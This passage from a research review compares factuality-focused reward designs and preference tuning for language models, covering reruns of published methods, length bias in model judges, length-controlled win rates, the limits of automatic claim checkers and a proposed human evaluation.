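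A follow-up, *From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), varied only the reward and kept the training questions, settings and judges fixed. Some of the rewards use a rubric, a list of points that a good answer to the particular question should cover. For a question about Leon Wildes, the rubric might require that he was an immigration lawyer and that he fought John Lennon's deportation. The score is 0.8 times the share of required points covered, plus up to 0.2 for optional points once all the required ones are covered. The lecture on immigration law covers one of the two required points, so it gets 0.4.

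In the table, "fully supported" is the share of answers with no unsupported sentences. The third column gives the number of factual sentences, whether true or false. The last column gives the win rate against a fixed opponent in creative writing, a task unlike most of the training.

| Reward | Fully supported | Rubric score | Factual sentences | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-4B** | | | | |
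| Original model | 21.4% | 0.459 | 16.0 | 20.8% |
| Truth only | 41.2% | 0.334 | 11.7 | 10.8% |
| Truth, detail and judge | 30.8% | 0.418 | 19.9 | 20.6% |
| Truth, rubric and judge | 27.3% | 0.499 | 24.9 | 29.2% |
| Rubric only | 9.7% | 0.546 | 36.0 | 37.6% |
| **DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B** | | | | |
| Original model | 20.6% | 0.364 | 19.4 | 4.6% |
| Truth only | 51.2% | 0.163 | 8.6 | 1.6% |
| Truth, detail and judge | 49.6% | 0.223 | 8.9 | 2.4% |
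| Truth, rubric and judge | 38.2% | 0.461 | 17.8 | 5.8% |
| Rubric only | 14.9% | 0.528 | 34.5 | 5.6% |

Training Qwen3-4B with only a factuality reward halved its creative-writing win rate, even though stories contain few factual claims. Adding rewards for detail and for a judge's assessment restored the win rate to its starting level but lowered the share of fully supported answers by ten points. Adding the same rewards made little difference for the DeepSeek model.

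The weights may explain the weak effect. Wang and colleagues adapted the reward of Chen and colleagues and kept 0.1 as the value of the judge's vote, but replaced precision with the all-or-nothing score. One bad sentence can now cost a full point, ten times as much as the judge's vote. In the original reward, turning one true claim out of 25 into a false one costs about 0.04, so the vote outweighs two such errors. The follow-up therefore tested a much weaker helpfulness signal than the original, at least when some of the answers being compared were flawless. (When none is, the truth scores are all zero, and only detail and the judge separate them.)

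The reward that combines truth, rubric and judge weights them at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. It was the only reward that improved both support and creative writing for both Qwen and DeepSeek compared with the original models, though DeepSeek's 1.2-point gain in writing is tiny. Models trained with it were also considerably less accurate than those trained with the truth reward alone. With the rubric alone, the models covered more of the required points, but more than nine in ten of Qwen's answers contained an unsupported sentence.

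*Baichuan-M3* (2026), a paper on a medical model, makes the weight of the factuality penalty an S-shaped function of the task reward, rather than fixing it. It also weights claims by importance, so a model can't dilute a serious error with trivial true claims, as it could under FActScore's equal weights.

*Only Say What You Know* reran training on four models with the VeriScore reward and with the binary reward. The scores are VeriScore's F1, averaged over five test sets.

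| | Original model | Online, VeriScore | Online, binary truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 |

The two rewards produced almost equal scores on every model, and on the two smaller Qwen models both changed the score by less than a point. F1 measures detail as well as precision, so gains in precision may have come with losses in detail. But it ignores relevance, so it could not have detected the drop in helpfulness that Chen, Asai and colleagues found with the VeriScore reward.

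### Retraining the published methods

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* retrained models with both the three-part reward and FLAME. The three-part reward run lasted 400 steps, compared with about 3,700 in the original, and trained only a small add-on to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Precision rose from 35.8% to 36.9% on biographies and from 61.9% to 64.7% on fact-seeking instructions, against published gains of about 20 points on similar tests. The number of supported claims fell slightly on both. Leaving out the judge made no measurable difference, but with so little training it had little chance to affect the results.

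In the rerun, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell from 41.6% to 23.1%, a side effect that six tests of long answers could not show. Accuracy was already down to 23.6% after SFT, so nearly all of the loss came from teaching the model to reason in a fixed format, and neither the truth reward nor the judge seems to have caused it.

The reproduction of FLAME used the original Llama-2 70B. Lin and colleagues had not released their reward models or code, so the replication team used open fact-checking tools instead and measured win rates with a newer judge.

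| Retrained Llama-2 70B | Biography precision | FAVA precision | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SFT | 53.9% | 54.7% | 26.1% |
| Plain SFT, helpfulness-only DPO | 51.6% | 51.5% | 50.0% |
| Changed SFT | 54.6% | 54.2% | 19.3% |
| Full FLAME | 54.2% | 50.9% | 37.7% |

Full FLAME was again more accurate on biographies than helpfulness-only training, but by 2.6 points instead of the published 5.6, and it was not more accurate on FAVA. Helpfulness differed more from the published results, with a win rate of 37.7% instead of 51.2%. About half of the gap to the helpfulness-only model seems to come from the changed SFT stage, which lowered the win rate from 26.1% to 19.3% before any preference tuning. In the original study, that stage did not reduce helpfulness.

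A difference in the training pairs may account for some of the rest. The reproduction describes FLAME as ranking answers to fact-seeking requests by precision and answers to other requests by instruction following. Lin and colleagues made instruction-following pairs for both kinds of request, then added the factuality pairs. If the retraining followed the reproduction's description, the model received no helpfulness signal on fact-seeking requests, where truth and helpfulness compete.

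The same team also trained FLAME on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which appears to be the only test of its joint DPO on a newer model. Precision went from 35.1% to 33.8% on biographies and from 61.8% to 62.1% on fact-seeking instructions. Neither change was significant. The number of supported claims fell from 12.0 to 10.6 on biographies and from 19.9 to 18.2 on fact-seeking instructions. This was again a small add-on and a single run, and without a win rate we can't tell whether the model became more helpful in exchange for the lost detail.

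## What the length and helpfulness scores leave uncertain

Even a study that reports a win rate may not have measured helpfulness, because judges can prefer an answer for its length. In FLAME, win rates rose almost in step with length:

| All AlpacaEval prompts | Length | Win rate | Predicted from length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SFT | 897 | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| Factuality-only DPO | 1,160 | 40.8% | 37.6% |
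| Helpfulness-only DPO | 1,470 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Joint DPO | 1,474 | 51.7% | 50.2% |

The predictions come from a straight line through the plain SFT and helpfulness-only models, so they fit those two exactly. They miss the other two by only 3.2 and 1.5 points. The joint and helpfulness-only models wrote equally long answers, so length can't have distorted the comparison between them. But the joint model scored 10.9 points higher than the factuality-only model, and its answers were 27% longer, so it is unclear whether joint tuning restored helpfulness or mainly length.

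### How much judges favor long answers

Dubois and colleagues tested the judge by changing only the prompt given to GPT-4 Turbo, so the model's knowledge stayed the same. GPT-4 Turbo scores 50% against its own ordinary answers. It scored 22.9% when asked to be as concise as possible and 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible. The judge was also GPT-4 Turbo, as it was in FLAME, so a gap of 10.9 points is well within what a change in length can produce.

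A detailed answer may deserve to win, though. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) used 50 pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. An unbiased judge should have called each pair a tie. The length score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. The formatting score is calculated the same way, comparing Markdown-formatted text with plain prose that has the same content.

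| Judge | Length | Formatting |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

With 50 pairs, the standard error of a length score can reach 0.14, so the results for GPT-4o and Claude could easily be due to chance. One passage of the paper says that all five models prefer concise answers, which these figures contradict. In 25 other pairs, the shorter answer was a cut-off version of the longer one, and every judge picked the complete answer at least 88% of the time. Length bias therefore depends on the judge, and a judge that has it can still reject an incomplete answer.

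*MTalk-Bench* (2025) found that both people and model judges favor longer responses in spoken dialogues, with a bias of 12.9% for people and 17.3% for model judges.

### What a length-controlled win rate corrects

Dubois and colleagues correct for length with a regression that predicts the judge's choice. With the model-specific terms written as single symbols, the predicted chance of a win is

$$\sigma\left(\theta + \phi\tanh\left(\frac{\ell_m-\ell_b}{s}\right) + \psi\gamma_x\right)$$

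Here $\theta$ is the general gap between the tested model and the baseline, $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of their answers, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the length differences. The fitted number $\phi$ measures how strongly the verdicts follow length, and $\psi\gamma_x$ adjusts for the difficulty of instruction $x$. The tanh makes extra length count for less and less. The length-controlled win rate is the average prediction over all instructions with the middle term set to zero.

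If $\theta = -0.4$, $\phi = 0.8$ and the tested model's answer is one standard deviation longer, the predicted win rate, ignoring the instruction term, is $\sigma(-0.4 + 0.61)$, or 55%. Without the length term it is $\sigma(-0.4)$, or 40%. These numbers are invented, but removing the length term can also change which of two real models wins more often. *Enhancing Small LLM Alignment through Margin-Based Objective Modifications under Resource Constraints* (2025) found that most of the tuning methods it compared raised the ordinary win rate, while many lowered the length-controlled one. In *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026), the model with the longest answers also had the largest gap between the two rates, at 4.6 points.

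The correction works fairly well. It raises GPT-4 Turbo's score under the concise prompt from 22.9% to 41.9% and lowers its score under the detailed prompt from 64.3% to 51.6%. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote between anonymous models, rises from 0.94 to 0.98. But an older GPT-4's score still ranges from 21.6% to 33.8% depending on the prompt. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) also reports that one model's length-controlled rate varied between 23% and 29% when only the requested length changed.

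A deeper problem is that some of what makes an answer helpful also makes it longer. If joint tuning adds correct facts, the answers get longer, and correcting for length also removes some of the credit for those facts. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes earlier work that attributes most of the advantage of long answers to the extra information in them. That earlier work proposes AdapAlpaca, which compares each answer with a reference answer of similar length instead of estimating what would happen at equal length.

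Length control could also inflate a factuality-tuned model's score. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters and left intact only the good ones that were about as long as the baseline's. The regression attributed the losses to length, which raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. A small penalty on $\phi$ reduced this to 12.2%. A model that gives very short answers on unfamiliar subjects would produce a milder version of the same pattern.

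### Controlled rates in the factuality studies

Lin et al. and Chen et al. report only win rates that aren't corrected for length for their joint methods. Huang and Chen use GPT-4's grades on MT-Bench, also without a length correction. Readers therefore can't tell how much of each method's helpfulness would remain if the responses compared were equally long.

Chen, Asai and colleagues report both the ordinary and the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates, but for training without a helpfulness signal. Their all-or-nothing truth reward shortened Qwen3-8B's answers but barely changed either rate (the ordinary one went from 59.4% to 59.3%), so shorter answers don't necessarily lower the win rate.

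Their VeriScore reward shows that a loss of helpfulness can also be real. It lowered the controlled rate and cut the model's score on Arena-Hard, a benchmark with a correction for style, from 18.7 to 14.9. Length bias is also unlikely to explain the 37.8% win rate of Chen and colleagues' DPO model, because its training pairs were of similar length and the judge, GPT-4o, was nearly neutral on length in Soumik's test.

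### Claims per 1,000 units of length

FLAME's published averages allow a rough check of where the extra detail came from. Dividing the claim counts by the answer lengths gives supported and unsupported claims per 1,000 units of length (almost certainly characters).

| Supported / unsupported | Helpfulness-only DPO | Factuality-only DPO | Joint DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 16.5 / 23.4 | 17.0 / 20.5 | 17.0 / 21.7 |
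| Fact-seeking AlpacaEval prompts | 14.4 / 21.8 | 14.7 / 15.9 | 15.1 / 18.8 |
| FAVA | 18.2 / 17.4 | 18.1 / 14.4 | 19.1 / 16.4 |

On each test, the three models make nearly the same number of supported claims for a given length of text. They differ mainly in how many unsupported claims they make. This suggests that the instruction-following pairs restored detail by making the model write more, and that the factuality pairs made the text more accurate but not more detailed for its length.

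In biographies, however, joint tuning restored detail as well as length. The joint model's biographies were 229 units longer than the factuality-only model's and had 3.9 more supported claims, which is again 17 per 1,000 added units. The added text also had 28 unsupported claims per 1,000 units.

Averages can't prove this account because they don't show how a model's answers vary from question to question. Suppose one model writes two biographies of 1,000 characters, each with 17 supported claims. Another writes 500 characters with 2 supported claims about an obscure person, and 1,500 characters with 32 about a famous one. Both average 17 supported claims per 1,000 characters, but only the second model writes less when it has less accurate information to give.

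Length could also have caused part of the difference in errors. On all three tests, the model with the longer answers has more unsupported claims per 1,000 units. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for biographies of different lengths and changed nothing else. Factual precision fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at about 500.

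Zhao and colleagues tested three explanations for why longer text is less accurate. Planting an error in the first sentence did not make later sentences less accurate, and neither did putting a longer section before the one they scored. But 400 words on one part of a person's life were 2.3 to 2.9 points less accurate than 200 words on each of two parts. They conclude that the model uses its most reliable facts first and then runs out of them.

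This effect looks too small to explain FLAME's results by itself. The helpfulness-only biographies are about 55 words longer than the factuality-only ones, if the reported lengths are in characters. At GPT-4o's average rate of decline, that would lower precision by about half a point, but the actual difference is 4.8 points. Llama-2 presumably has fewer reliable facts to draw on, so its precision could fall faster, but it would have to fall about nine times as fast to explain the whole difference.

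The claim counts also come from biographies, while the overall win rates come from everyday requests. Lin and colleagues did not report which model's biographies a judge would prefer, so claim density in the biographies can't explain the win rates.

### Limits of claim checkers

All of these counts depend on a checker that may lack the evidence it needs. Zhao and colleagues had three people check 786 claims from biographies using the whole internet. FActScore's verdicts matched the majority's on only 70% of the claims, mainly because it checks them against a single Wikipedia page. For example, a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty includes the true claim that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*, which fails because Flaherty's page doesn't mention it. Zhao and colleagues' own checker, which searches Google when Wikipedia doesn't support a claim, matched the human verdicts on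 89%.

In training, a checker of the first kind penalizes true details from outside the main article. Huang and Chen say that "supported" in their work means supported by Wikipedia, not true in general. Their checker's counts of supported claims correlate at 0.93 with those of SAFE, a checker that uses Google, but its counts of unsupported claims correlate at only 0.82 and are therefore less reliable.

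Checkers also give full credit to trivial claims, and most don't test whether a claim answers the question. SAFE has a relevance check, but Zhao and colleagues left it out of their tool because they saw no completely irrelevant statements in the answers they examined. Leaving it out may be reasonable when scoring an ordinary model, but it is riskier in training, where Chen and colleagues found that irrelevant but true claims can raise the reward.

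Lin and colleagues describe the original FActScore as penalizing answers with fewer than ten claims (presumably in its software, since the published formula has no such term). They dropped this penalty when evaluating FLAME because they assumed that the AlpacaEval comparison already covers whether an answer is detailed enough. Dropping it probably changed the averages little, since even the factuality-only model made about 44 claims per biography. But the biographies are a separate test from AlpacaEval, so AlpacaEval results can't show whether the model wrote only three sentences about an obscure person. AlpacaEval's judge may also reward length instead of detail.

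Similar checkers in training and testing can also make the same mistakes. Chen and colleagues trained with a fast version of VeriScore and tested with the original, which runs on different models. They call this partial evidence against overfitting. It is only partial because both versions extract claims and search Google in much the same way. They acknowledge that training may have fitted the model to VeriScore's quirks.

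Chen, Asai and colleagues use a test that is more independent of their reward, because their binary reward scores whole answers while the test counts separate claims. The competing VeriScore reward used the same claim-extraction prompt as the test but still produced lower precision than the binary reward.

### What people have rated

Human raters have mostly checked facts. Tian and colleagues hired people only for fact-checking. They used GPT-3.5 to check relevance, but skipped that check for biographies because nearly every claim was about the right person. Lin and colleagues used human error labels only to test their factuality scorer. Soumik's two human raters judged only formatting. They preferred Markdown 57% of the time on 30 pairs, while every model judge except GPT-4o preferred it at least 73% of the time.

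Lin and colleagues, Huang and Chen, and Chen and colleagues all rely on model judges for their helpfulness results. Chen and colleagues give cost as their reason for not including human validation, citing the estimate of $4 to check one long answer. At that price, checking two models' answers to 100 questions would cost $800, so a small sample seems affordable.

Chatbot Arena votes don't resolve this uncertainty. Dubois and colleagues treat them as the standard to match, but note that voters may respond more to surface features than to accuracy.

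### Separating length, detail and helpfulness

A better comparison would start from one model and train two versions with the same settings, one for factuality alone and one for both factuality and instruction following. Both would answer the same 400 questions, and people would choose between the answers without knowing which model wrote them. With 400 independent choices, the standard error of a win rate is at most 2.5 percentage points.

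The raters would compare the two models under three conditions. In the first, the prompt sets no length. In the second, the prompt states a length, such as 200 words, and the researchers sample several answers from each model and keep a pair whose lengths are within 5% of each other. In the third, the researchers keep only length-matched pairs that also have about the same number of supported claims.

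| If raters prefer the joint model | The likely reason is |
|---|---|
| Only when each model chooses its length | Length, and whatever comes with it |
| Also at equal length, but not at equal detail | More correct facts in the same space |
| Even at equal length and detail | Relevance, organization or tone |

The third condition would exclude questions on which the models never match, so its result would apply to a narrower set. People with open internet access should count the supported claims, at least on a sample, because an automatic checker's mistakes would make the matching inaccurate.

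Half of the raters should see which claims are false before they choose. If the joint model's lead is smaller among these raters, part of its apparent helpfulness came from false claims that readers would not have wanted.
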